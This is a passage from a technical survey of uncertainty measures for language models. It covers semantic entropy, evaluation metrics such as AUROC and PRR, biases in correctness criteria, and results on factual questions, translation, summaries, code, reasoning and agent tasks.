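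If the split of seven, two and one leaves one meaning unseen, the solution is *m* ≈ 0.095, and the shares shrink to 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. A meaning with probability 0.09 has a 61% chance of appearing in ten samples, so the formula divides its contribution to the entropy by 0.61. The corrected entropy is 1.00 nats, up from 0.80.

McCabe and Huang tested SENECA on 72 simulated distributions with ten samples each. When the options were equally likely and outnumbered the samples, the typical error fell from 1.39 nats to 0.49. The benefit for detecting wrong answers was much smaller. Across five language models and six question sets, SENECA had a slightly higher AUROC than semantic entropy, but so did several older corrections, and these methods were within about 0.0006 of one another. The best measure was Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue sum, which doesn't estimate entropy. AUROC depends only on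 how a measure ranks questions, so a correction that raises most scores by similar amounts has little effect on it. When all the samples agree, SENECA gives 0, so it can't help in the 35% of cases where the second meaning never appears.

### What the measures cost

Seifi and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes 6 times as much computation as a single answer when it uses five samples and 11 times as much when it uses ten, counting the answer itself. Going from five to ten samples raised its average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.71. Kernel language entropy reached 0.74 with the same ten samples and the same amount of computation. Methods that also rephrase the prompt need at least one model call for each version.

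Comparing the responses adds computation. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and checking entailment in both directions takes 90 checks. Measures with graded similarity compare every pair, but semantic entropy usually compares fewer, because it checks each response against only one member of each group. For the split of seven, two and one, it compares 11 pairs if the largest group comes first and the smallest last. Kuhn and colleagues considered the added computation small, since their classifier compared a pair faster than the main model generated one token. The checks cost more if a commercial model does them, as GPT-3.5 did in the sentence-length experiments of Farquhar and colleagues.

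The CU score needs no entailment checks, but it does need many embeddings. For ten responses, the first half of the score needs only ten embeddings. The second half needs one for each partial response, which comes to 2,500 if each response has 50 tokens and each position has five candidates.

Long texts require by far the most model calls. The biographies that Farquhar and colleagues studied contained about seven claims each. Each claim took two calls to write the questions and 18 to answer them, so checking one biography took about 140 calls, not counting entailment checks.

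## How is a measure tested against task success?

To test a measure, researchers generate responses to a set of prompts and check whether those with higher uncertainty scores fail more often. Liang and colleagues divide the test design into three choices. The target is the property the score should predict, the criterion decides whether each response has that property, and the metric compares the scores with the resulting labels. When a score applies to a prompt rather than to a single response, researchers often generate a separate answer at a low temperature and label that one, as Wang and Zhang describe.

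The usual target is correctness, which 146 of the 159 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey use. Eleven papers test whether a supplied source supports the response, and three test whether the question is clear enough to have an answer. A response can be supported but incorrect, for example when the model repeats the wrong year for a battle from a document. A measure that predicts correctness well may therefore predict support badly.

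### AUROC

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is easiest to calculate by comparing pairs of responses. Suppose three responses succeed, with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two fail, with scores of 0.4 and 0.9. Pairing each success with each failure makes six pairs, and a pair is ranked correctly if the success has the lower score. The successes at 0.1 and 0.2 score below both failures, which makes four correct pairs. The success at 0.6 scores below 0.9 but above 0.4, which adds one more. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, which is 5/6, or 0.83. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) counts a tie as half a correct pair, so a measure that gives every response the same score gets 0.5.

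AUROC doesn't depend on the overall success rate because it is computed only from pairs of one success and one failure. If each of the three successes occurred ten times, the success rate would rise from 60% to 94%, but 50 of 60 pairs would be ranked correctly and the AUROC would still be 0.83. A developer who knows only the AUROC can't tell how many answers will be wrong.

Chen and colleagues object that easy cases dominate AUROC and hide the most dangerous errors, which are wrong answers with low uncertainty. They propose limiting false alarms to a very small share of successes, such as 0.1%, and reporting the share of failures the measure still catches. In the example above, a threshold that flags no successes catches only the failure at 0.9, half of the failures. This method needs a lot of data, since 0.1% of 1,000 successes is one response.

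### Prediction rejection ratio

PRR measures how much average quality rises as a system drops its most uncertain responses. The table shows this for the same five responses. The perfect order drops both failures first, and random dropping leaves the expected success rate unchanged.

| Responses dropped | By uncertainty | Perfect order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
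| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.600 |

The second response to go is the success at 0.6, so the success rate falls at that step. With *A* as the average of each column, the ratio is

$$PRR = \frac{A_{\text{uncertainty}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}} = \frac{0.803 - 0.600}{0.870 - 0.600} = 0.75$$

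A negative value means that the measure does worse than random dropping.

Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) uses it for programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, where quality is the graph's similarity to a reference graph.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers PRR because the scaling makes it resilient to unbalanced labels. The balance of labels can still affect PRR. If each success in the example occurred ten times, PRR would rise from 0.75 to 0.79.

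PRR values from different papers may not be comparable either, because papers stop rejecting responses at different points. *ReDAct* (2026) stops at a rejection rate of 50%, so that higher rates can't inflate the quality of the remaining responses. With that limit, the five responses have a PRR of 0.52 instead of 0.75. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) rejects responses until none are left and assigns the empty set a quality of 1.

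Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so neither shows that a score is a probability. Dividing all five scores by ten changes neither result, but the new scores, read as probabilities of failure, would all be below 10%, even though two of the five responses failed. A score of 0.4 for every response would match the failure rate exactly but have an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration metrics test whether scores match failure rates, but 81 of the 146 papers on correctness report only ranking metrics.

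### How a criterion labels a response

Exact match is the strictest criterion, and word-overlap criteria are more lenient. ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap criterion, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the response, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The F1 score combines them:

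$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference is "George Washington". The response "The first president of the USA was George Washington" has a precision of 2/9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.36. The response "George Bush" has a precision and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is also 0.5. Because the wrong answer scores higher, any F1 cut-off that accepts the right answer also accepts the wrong one. Recall alone would separate them, but it would also accept "George Washington or John Adams".

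Other criteria compare the meaning of the response with that of the reference, using an entailment classifier or embeddings. A language model can also act as a judge that labels the response, given the question and the reference. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* labels each response "correct", "incorrect" or "refused", and is instructed to mark answers of the form "X or Y" as incorrect.

Researchers also have to decide how to count refusals. When a model consistently refuses a question, semantic entropy is zero, which is read as a prediction of success. Counting such refusals as failures therefore lowers the measure's AUROC, and excluding them from the test avoids this.

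AUROC needs a yes-or-no label, so researchers must choose a cut-off for any graded criterion. In *MCQA-Eval*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied only the cut-off for one model's answers to a set of conversational questions. One measure ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the cut-off.

### How the criterion can decide the winner

Random labelling errors are the less serious problem. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that if successes and failures are equally common and a criterion flips each label with probability *p*, a measure with a true AUROC of *A* appears to have an AUROC of *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a measure at 0.80 drops to 0.74 and one at 0.70 drops to 0.66. The gap narrows, but with enough data the better measure still scores higher.

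Errors in the correctness criterion are worse when they depend on something the measure also responds to. Take four responses: one short and correct, one long and correct, one short and wrong, and one long and wrong. An uncertainty measure that only counts words has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. If the criterion penalises length and marks the long correct response as a failure, the AUROC rises to 0.83, although the word count still contains no information about correctness. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that any such shared bias distorts AUROC and can change the ranking of measures.

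Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures against seven criteria for judging correctness, using four models of about 7 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. The ranking of the measures changed with the criterion. Sequence probability gives longer responses higher uncertainty, and ROUGE-L's F1 score tends to mark longer responses wrong, so the two can agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Response length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive under word-overlap and embedding criteria but came last when a language model judged the answers. Four human annotators labelled each of 450 answers, and the model-based judges agreed with them more closely than the other criteria did.

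*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates six published measures, using GPT-4o-mini instead of ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 to judge whether answers are correct. It tests them on two open models and three question sets of about 3,600 to 4,200 questions each. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet are calculated from the network's internal states.

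| Measure | Labels from ROUGE-L | Labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. The paper gives perplexity's fall as 45.9%, but that is a percentage of the lower score. As a percentage of the original 0.852, the fall is 31%. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average AUROC of semantic entropy across the three sets rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760.

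The judge also made mistakes. Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with 74% of the judge's "wrong" labels, compared with 40% of ROUGE-L's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

The two studies differ on length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length predicted errors even with the judge's labels. When Mistral's prompt included five example answers, the average length of its sampled responses had a mean AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. The studies may differ because Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which limits how much length can vary. Length may therefore be a real sign of error on some tasks, but it can easily mislead. Duplicating the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers four times raised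 an AUROC based on ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no new content.

A researcher could benefit from this sensitivity, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the criterion that made each of 14 measures look best. Perplexity ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time when they averaged over several judges, and 44% of the time with a favourable criterion. For a measure based on the least likely token in the response, the figure rose from 12.5% to 50%.

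### What a sound test needs

Developers should draw the prompts from the task the system will perform and hold some out, to be used only for the final result. They can use the rest to choose the temperature, the number of samples and any cut-offs. Chen and colleagues compare reporting only the best result after extensive tuning to p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant). They recommend reporting AUROC over a range of settings.

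An exact criterion removes the need for a judge. Programs can run unit tests on code or compare a math answer with a known value, and Chen and colleagues argue that every measure should pass such a test before anyone applies it to open-ended text. Liu and colleagues get exact labels from multiple-choice questions by scoring each option as if the model had written it. This works for confidence in a single response but not for prompt-level uncertainty, which is the same for every option. The options may also be answers the model would never have given.

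If the task needs a judge, people should check a random sample of its labels. *Why Don't You Know?* used 150 answers for each type of question, 50 from each of three models. People should check short and long responses separately, because a judge can agree closely with them overall and still make most of its mistakes on long answers. The judge should also be a model that the measure doesn't use, since Santilli and colleagues warn that errors shared by the judge and the measure could inflate the result.

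The same judge can give different labels on repeated calls. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with one judge, the estimated AUROC could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, as large as many differences between measures. Averaging the separate AUROCs from four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges reduced it little further.

Every test should include simple baselines such as response length and sequence probability. If a measure that takes ten samples predicts success no better than response length, the extra computation has no clear benefit. A baseline can also reveal a flaw in the test data. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got nearly perfect scores on widely used benchmarks with a simple text comparison that used no information from inside the model.

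Finally, a result needs a confidence interval, and the bootstrap is a common way to get one. A program draws responses from the test set at random, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, and then recalculates the AUROC. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the AUROCs form the interval. If the test set has several responses per prompt, the program should draw prompts instead and include all the responses to each one, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent.

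The width of the interval depends mostly on how many examples have the rarer outcome. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 from 100 successes and 100 failures has a margin of error of about ±0.07. With 180 successes and 20 failures, the margin is about ±0.13. To compare two measures, researchers should calculate both AUROCs on each resampled set and use the differences between them to find an interval, because both measures are tested on the same easy and hard questions.

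## How well do the measures predict the quality of a single answer?

On short factual questions, good conceptual measures usually have an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85. The measures predict quality much less well for translations and summaries, where some that work well on trivia are close to useless. Conceptual measures need several responses instead of one. They usually beat structural measures on short answers but can do worse on longer texts.

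### Short factual answers

In June 2026, Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only the text of a model's responses, which rules out structural measures. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each of four sets. TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and CoQA (conversations about a passage) had open-ended answers. The fourth set was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Methods that compare samples usually drew five at a temperature of 1, and GPT-5.1 judged the open-ended answers against a reference.

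The table gives the average AUROC of selected methods. A dash means that the comparison has no result for that combination.

| Method | Evidence it uses | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerConf | stated confidence and agreement across several prompts | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| VPD, five samples | stated probabilities of several candidate answers | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| DiNCo | stated confidence in rival answers, and agreement | 0.817 | – |
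| SelfCheckGPT | contradictions between the answer and the samples | 0.783 | – |
| Kernel language entropy | graded similarity of samples | 0.781 | – |
| VPD, one response | stated probabilities of several candidate answers | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Embedding dispersion | cosine distance between samples | 0.765 | – |
| Semantic entropy | samples grouped by meaning | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| T3 | arguments for every option | – | 0.858 |
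| UF | entropy of samples, and commitment to an option | – | 0.856 |

The methods that did best on open-ended questions compare candidate answers or combine several signals. DiNCo asks the model for several candidates and its confidence in each. If the model states 0.9 for its best answer and 0.6 for an incompatible one, DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.5 to get 0.6. It then averages this with the agreement among the samples, so an agreement of 0.8 gives a final score of 0.7. VPD has the model divide a probability of 1 among several candidates and "none of the above". These methods all ask the model for its confidence, which may or may not work as a probability.

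VPD with five samples had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA, SteerConf on HotpotQA and DiNCo on CoQA. The comparison slightly favours some methods because they were not all tested on the same answers. The methods that only compare samples all scored one set of answers, but SteerConf and VPD choose their own final answers, so they were tested on a different mix of correct and incorrect ones.

The choice of formula mattered less than the task and the model. The average AUROCs of the 11 methods that only compare samples differed by at most 0.03. The AUROC of semantic entropy alone ranged from 0.69 for GPT-5-mini on CoQA to 0.82 for Qwen3-30B on TriviaQA. Methods that check for entailment or contradiction tended to do slightly better than those that use embeddings. Wang and Zhang suggest this is because two answers can have similar embeddings but give different dates or names.

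### Answers from a fixed set

Semantic entropy did worse on multiple choice, probably because so many questions tie at a score of zero. The two best methods make the model consider the options it didn't choose. T3 prompts the model to argue for each option in turn, then to give probabilities after reading all the arguments. UF replaces the model's choice with "all other options are wrong" and checks what the model picks next.

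A method that takes less computation is to extract the final answer from each response and calculate the entropy of those answers, without a classifier to compare meanings. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, call this measure answer instability. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 130 prompts, for 520 prompt-model pairs. The prompts were 50 grade-school math problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as writing a sentence without digits. The models answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the most common answer counted as the final one.

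All five answers agreed in 421 pairs, and 9.5% of those final answers were wrong. In the other 99 pairs, 61.6% were wrong. Predicting errors only from whether all five answers agreed would give an AUROC of about 0.76. But 40 of the 101 errors came from pairs with complete agreement, and no measure that relies on disagreement among these samples could detect them.

The AUROC was 0.963 for constraints, 0.680 for math and 0.656 for multiple choice. The constraint figure is less useful than it looks because the extracted "answer" is whether the response satisfies the constraint, which is also the criterion for success. A developer who can run that check already knows which responses fail. The math figure has a margin of error of about ±0.17, by the usual approximation, because the models got only 12 of 200 problems wrong.

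Arana and colleagues also found that answer instability predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy, but their version of semantic entropy grouped the extracted answers by exact match, which made the two measures practically the same. The result supports skipping the entailment classifier when answers are numbers or option letters, but it provides little evidence about free-text answers.

### Are consistent answers more often correct?

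Measures that compare samples rely on the assumption that correct answers resemble the model's other responses more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* on eight datasets: three of questions, two of news articles to summarise, and three of requests to turn into SQL, a database query language. For each prompt they drew 30 samples, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Their main measure of similarity was the number of distinct words two responses share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

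In all eight datasets, correct answers were on average more similar to the other responses than wrong answers were, as assumed. On Natural Questions, the average similarity was 0.22 higher for correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was generally larger when Xiao and colleagues compared each answer only with the correct responses, but a developer can't do that without knowing which responses are correct.

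A pattern that appears in the average over a dataset may not hold for each question, so Xiao and colleagues split the questions into random groups and ran a significance test on each. On Natural Questions, the groups had to contain about five questions each before 60% of them showed a significant difference, partly because one question provides too little data for the test.

Two choices by Xiao and colleagues probably made the pattern look stronger. First, they mixed responses generated at different temperatures, which they confirmed increased the gap. High temperatures can produce garbled responses that are wrong and unlike the others. Second, for questions and summaries, they used word overlap to decide which responses were correct, so the similarity measure and the correctness criterion could share a bias. The SQL datasets avoid this second problem because a query counted as correct only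 if it returned the same result as the reference query.

The assumption also held for SQL, though less strongly on two of the datasets for a model fine-tuned to write SQL. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make the wrong queries less varied. If so, fine-tuning can improve a model at a task while making its mistakes harder to detect.

### Lists, translations and summaries

Many tasks have their own definition of a small or large error. A list that omits one item is better than a list with nothing right, but semantic entropy treats both simply as different from the correct list. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, measure disagreement in the task's own terms. Their program first converts each sampled response into the form the task requires, such as a label or a list. It then finds the answer with the smallest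 average distance from the samples. That smallest average is the Bayes risk, which serves as the uncertainty score:

$$R = \min_a \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} d(a, y_i)$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the *i*th converted sample, *M* is the number of samples and *d* is the distance that suits the task. The answer *a* can be one that the model never gave. For labels, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't, so the Bayes risk is 1 minus the share of the most common label. If ten samples are split seven, two and one among three labels, the Bayes risk is 0.3.

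For lists, the distance is the number of items that appear in one list but not the other. Suppose a model is asked ten times which countries border Luxembourg. Six responses list Belgium, France and Germany, three omit France, and one lists all three plus the Netherlands. The best answer includes every country that at least half the responses name, which gives Belgium, France and Germany. Four of the ten responses differ from it by one country each, so the risk is 0.4.

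Now suppose instead that three of the last four responses list only Austria and the other lists only Italy. The risk rises to 1.6, but the semantic entropy stays at 0.90 nats because the groups still contain six, three and one responses.

If a question has one correct answer, a high Bayes risk means that the responses are far from it on average. In the second case, even the list closest to the responses differs from them by 1.6 countries on average, so the correct list must differ from them by at least that much. A low risk does not show that the responses are correct, because they may agree on a wrong list.

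For translations, the program computes an embedding of each sample, scaled to a length of 1, and uses cosine distance. The Bayes risk is then 1 − ‖*m*‖, where *m* is the average of the embeddings. Embedding dispersion can be written in terms of the same quantity:

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{M}{M-1}\left(1-\|m\|^2\right)$$

With a fixed number of samples, both scores fall as ‖*m*‖ rises, so they rank prompts in the same order. The results for translation therefore also apply to the first half of Mohanty's CU score, if it uses the same embedding model.

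For summaries, the program extracts statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and counts those that appear in one summary but not another.

Tomov and colleagues tested Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, using 20 samples per prompt. The table gives the PRR averaged over the four models. COMET and AlignScore are trained models that score translations and factual consistency, respectively. CoCoA combines a structural and a conceptual measure.

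| Task and quality score | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | CoCoA | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer trivia (exact match) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lists of answers (F1) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Finnish–English translation (COMET) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| News summaries (AlignScore) | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

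On the fifth type of output, a probability distribution over answers, Bayes risk had a PRR of 0.69 and semantic entropy 0.61. Tomov and colleagues also ranked the measures for each model and averaged the ranks. Bayes risk had the best average rank on every type except single-answer trivia, where at least one other measure beat it for three of the four models.

The results for summaries depend heavily on the quality score. If quality is the number of statements that differ from the reference summary, Bayes risk has a PRR of 0.60, but Bayes risk also uses this number as its distance between summaries. With an F1 score over the statements, the PRR of Bayes risk falls to 0.26, lower than the 0.32 of SAR, a method that combines token weights with similarity between samples.

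The scores in the table also describe the quality of the combined answer with the lowest risk, which may differ from every response the model wrote. Tomov and colleagues report that Bayes risk remained a strong predictor when they scored the model's own beam-search response instead.

### Do conceptual measures beat structural ones?

The measures usually predict the quality of short answers. Xiao and colleagues compared average token log probability, a structural measure, with the average similarity between each response and the others. The table gives the AUROC of each, using the geometric mean for similarity.

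| Dataset | Token probability | Similarity to other responses |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Spider (text to SQL) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The Spider result is the most convincing, because its criterion doesn't depend on word overlap. The 0.10 lead on CoQA may be partly due to the bias that the similarity measure and the criterion share.

Tomov and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat sequence probability by 0.05 in PRR on trivia and 0.14 on lists, but lost by 0.07 on translation and 0.09 on summaries. This is probably because semantic entropy can rank prompts only if their samples form different numbers or sizes of groups. Good translations of one sentence nearly all match, while summaries that select different facts rarely do, so many prompts end up with similar scores. Kernel language entropy, which allows for partial similarity between samples, beat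 sequence probability on translation but didn't help with summaries.

Other comparisons favour conceptual measures, but by varying margins. McCabe and Huang tested five models on six question sets. Their comparison included several measures that use token probabilities, but the three measures with the highest overall AUROC used only text. *Why Don't You Know?* found that conceptual measures and those based on token probabilities nearly tied on questions with a single answer.

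LM-Polygraph, a 2025 benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, also covers both families. Arana and colleagues cite it as confirming that measures based on meaning outperform those based on tokens. Tomov and colleagues cite it as finding that asking a model for its confidence often works worst. That finding doesn't fit the strong results of VPD and SteerConf, perhaps because Wang and Zhang used newer models, and prompts that make the model compare answers or state its confidence several times.

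A developer who has access to log probabilities can combine the two families of measures. As Fadeeva and colleagues explain, CoCoA multiplies a structural score for the answer by the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. For example, a negative log probability of 1.2 and an average dissimilarity of 0.25 give a score of 0.3. In the table from Tomov and colleagues, CoCoA was at most 0.03 below the better of sequence probability and semantic entropy on each of the four quality scores, and it beat both on translation. When they scored lists by the number of wrong or missing items instead, CoCoA fell about 0.06 below semantic entropy. It is still a reasonable choice when the developer doesn't know in advance which kind of measure suits the task.

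Sequence probability needs no model calls beyond the one that generates the answer. The conceptual measures in these studies used 5 to 30 samples per prompt, and comparing the samples can also take a long time. McCabe and Huang estimate that their model runs took 30 to 35 hours of GPU time, and grouping the responses by meaning took about three days on an ordinary processor.

There are two ways to reduce the computation required. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, VPD with a single response had an AUROC of 0.771 on open-ended questions, slightly above the 0.761 of semantic entropy with five samples. Fadeeva and colleagues note that if a system already uses beam search to produce its answers, the other candidates are available for comparison with essentially no additional computation.

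## Do the measures predict success in code, long reasoning and agent tasks?

Measures that work on short answers often do much worse on programs, chains of reasoning and series of actions. Two correct programs can share almost no lines, so variation between samples is a weaker sign of failure. A single wrong operator can also break a long program, but measures that average over every token give that operator little weight, just as they do the decisive word in a long answer.

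### Standard measures on code

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) compared uncertainty measures on trivia, grade-school math and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems graded by unit tests. The table shows the AUROC of five measures on HumanEval for models that wrote code without reasoning first. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

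| Measure | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance on all four models, although its AUROC on trivia was 0.70 to 0.81 with the same models. One likely reason is that its entailment classifier was trained on ordinary sentences and can't detect whether two programs do the same thing. P(True) was the best of the five measures on both Qwen models and the worst on the smaller Llama model.

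The measures did no better on a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Ou and colleagues tested seven that need no token probabilities, and six had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.45. With 164 problems and a reported spread of about ±0.05, these results aren't clearly worse than chance, but they give no reason to trust the measures on code.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Researchers compare sampled programs by running them on a limited set of inputs and grouping those with identical outputs, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave identically (*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, 2026). Two programs in the same group may still differ on an untested input. The approach relies on correct programs producing the same outputs while wrong ones fail in different ways, a pattern that *UCoder* (2025) describes.

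He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, also measure how much the groups differ. Their score for the program shown to the user is

$$\sum_{i \neq c} p_i\, d_{c,i}$$

where *c* is the group that contains this program, *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*, and *d* is the share of inputs on which the two groups give different outputs. (Crashes have their own distances.) Suppose six of ten programs behave like the one shown, three differ from it on one input in ten, and one differs on every input. The score is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.13. If the three programs differed on every input too, the score would be 0.40. The entropy over the groups is 0.90 nats in both cases.

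On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.825 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.808 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with ten programs and ten inputs per problem. Semantic entropy, with a language model judging which programs match, had AUROCs of 0.687 and 0.639. DiffTrust, an earlier method that also runs the programs but treats any difference in behaviour as complete disagreement, had 0.606 and 0.688. Measuring the size of the disagreement therefore seems to matter as much as running the code.

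The reported AUROC was 0.844 for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Several other figures for the two models also match to three decimals, even though one model solved 31% of the problems and the other 49%. The matches may be a reporting error, so the Claude and Gemini results are safer evidence.

Comparing outputs works less well when a task has many valid outputs. For BigCodeBench, whose tasks can involve several files and random operations, He and colleagues instead grouped programs by which parts of the specification they satisfied, which gave an AUROC of 0.668.

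*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines three measures and tests them on five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The first averages only the five highest token entropies in the program. If the model is evenly split between "<" and "<=" at one position in a 1,000-token program, the entropy there is 0.69 nats. If every other position has an entropy of 0.02, the top five average 0.154 nats, compared with 0.021 for the whole program, so the decisive choice stands out. For the second measure, the model writes ten plans in plain language, and the measure is how much they differ. For the third, the model writes ten tests, and the measure is how many its program fails. Across four sets of problems, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best measure designed for ordinary text. It reached 0.852 on HumanEval with Qwen3-14B, so good predictions are possible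 on that benchmark.

Both the entropy measure and the tests have weaknesses. With Qwen3-14B, the entropy measure matched the best method that uses several samples, with less than a third of the compute, but its AUROC was only 0.570 on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Comments in the code can also make it less accurate. Its AUROC was 0.716 on code tokens alone and 0.375 on comments alone. The tests are a more direct check, but the same misreading of a problem may lead a model to write both a wrong program and tests that the program passes.

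### Chains of reasoning

A developer can compare the final answers of several reasoning chains or look for uncertainty within the chains. Final answers are easier to compare than reasoning steps, because two valid solutions can reach the same number by different steps. Ou and colleagues tested both approaches by prompting the four small models to reason step by step. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school math.

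| Measure | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| CoT-UQ (best version) | – | 0.57 |
| Topo-UQ | – | 0.46 |

The last two methods were designed for reasoning chains. CoT-UQ uses the consistency between the steps and the final answer, and Topo-UQ uses the stability of the intermediate steps. Both performed far worse than general methods that compare sampled responses. On trivia with the same model, they again scored between 0.44 and 0.54, while the eigenvalue sum reached 0.84.

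The improvement from reasoning is harder to interpret. Ou and colleagues report that reasoning improved ranking metrics on math by an average of 33%, but two of their three ranking metrics also rise when the model gets more answers right. Other metrics in the study imply that Qwen3-1.7B solved about 2% of the math problems without reasoning and 70% with it, so its answer-only results depend on very few correct answers. On HumanEval, reasoning lowered the ranking metrics by an average of about 2%.

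These results come from models with 1 to 4 billion parameters that reasoned only because they were prompted to. They don't show what happens when a model is trained to reason for thousands of tokens. The final-answer comparison by Arana and colleagues included larger models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those models made too few math errors to settle the question.

### Comparing an agent's runs

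An agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as searching a website or editing a file, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Most uncertainty research is still about single questions, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026).

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that knowing how often each step succeeds isn't enough to predict how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task needs all 20 of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds in 95% of runs. The task then succeeds in 36% of runs if failures are independent, 95% if the same 5% of runs fail at every step, and none if every run fails at exactly one step.

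One alternative is to repeat the task and compare what the agent does. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, published in October, compare actions only when runs reach the same state. A state covers the agent's current situation and relevant history, such as the objects it has moved. The program merges matching states from all the runs into one graph and calculates how often pairs of runs took the same action at each state. The consistency of the task is

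$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_v n_v S_v$$

where *N* is the total number of actions in all runs, *n*ᵥ is the number of runs that acted from state *v*, and *S*ᵥ is the share of pairs that chose the same action there. Uncertainty is 1 − *S*. A state that only one run reached has an *S*ᵥ of 0. If a run returns to a state, only its last action there counts.

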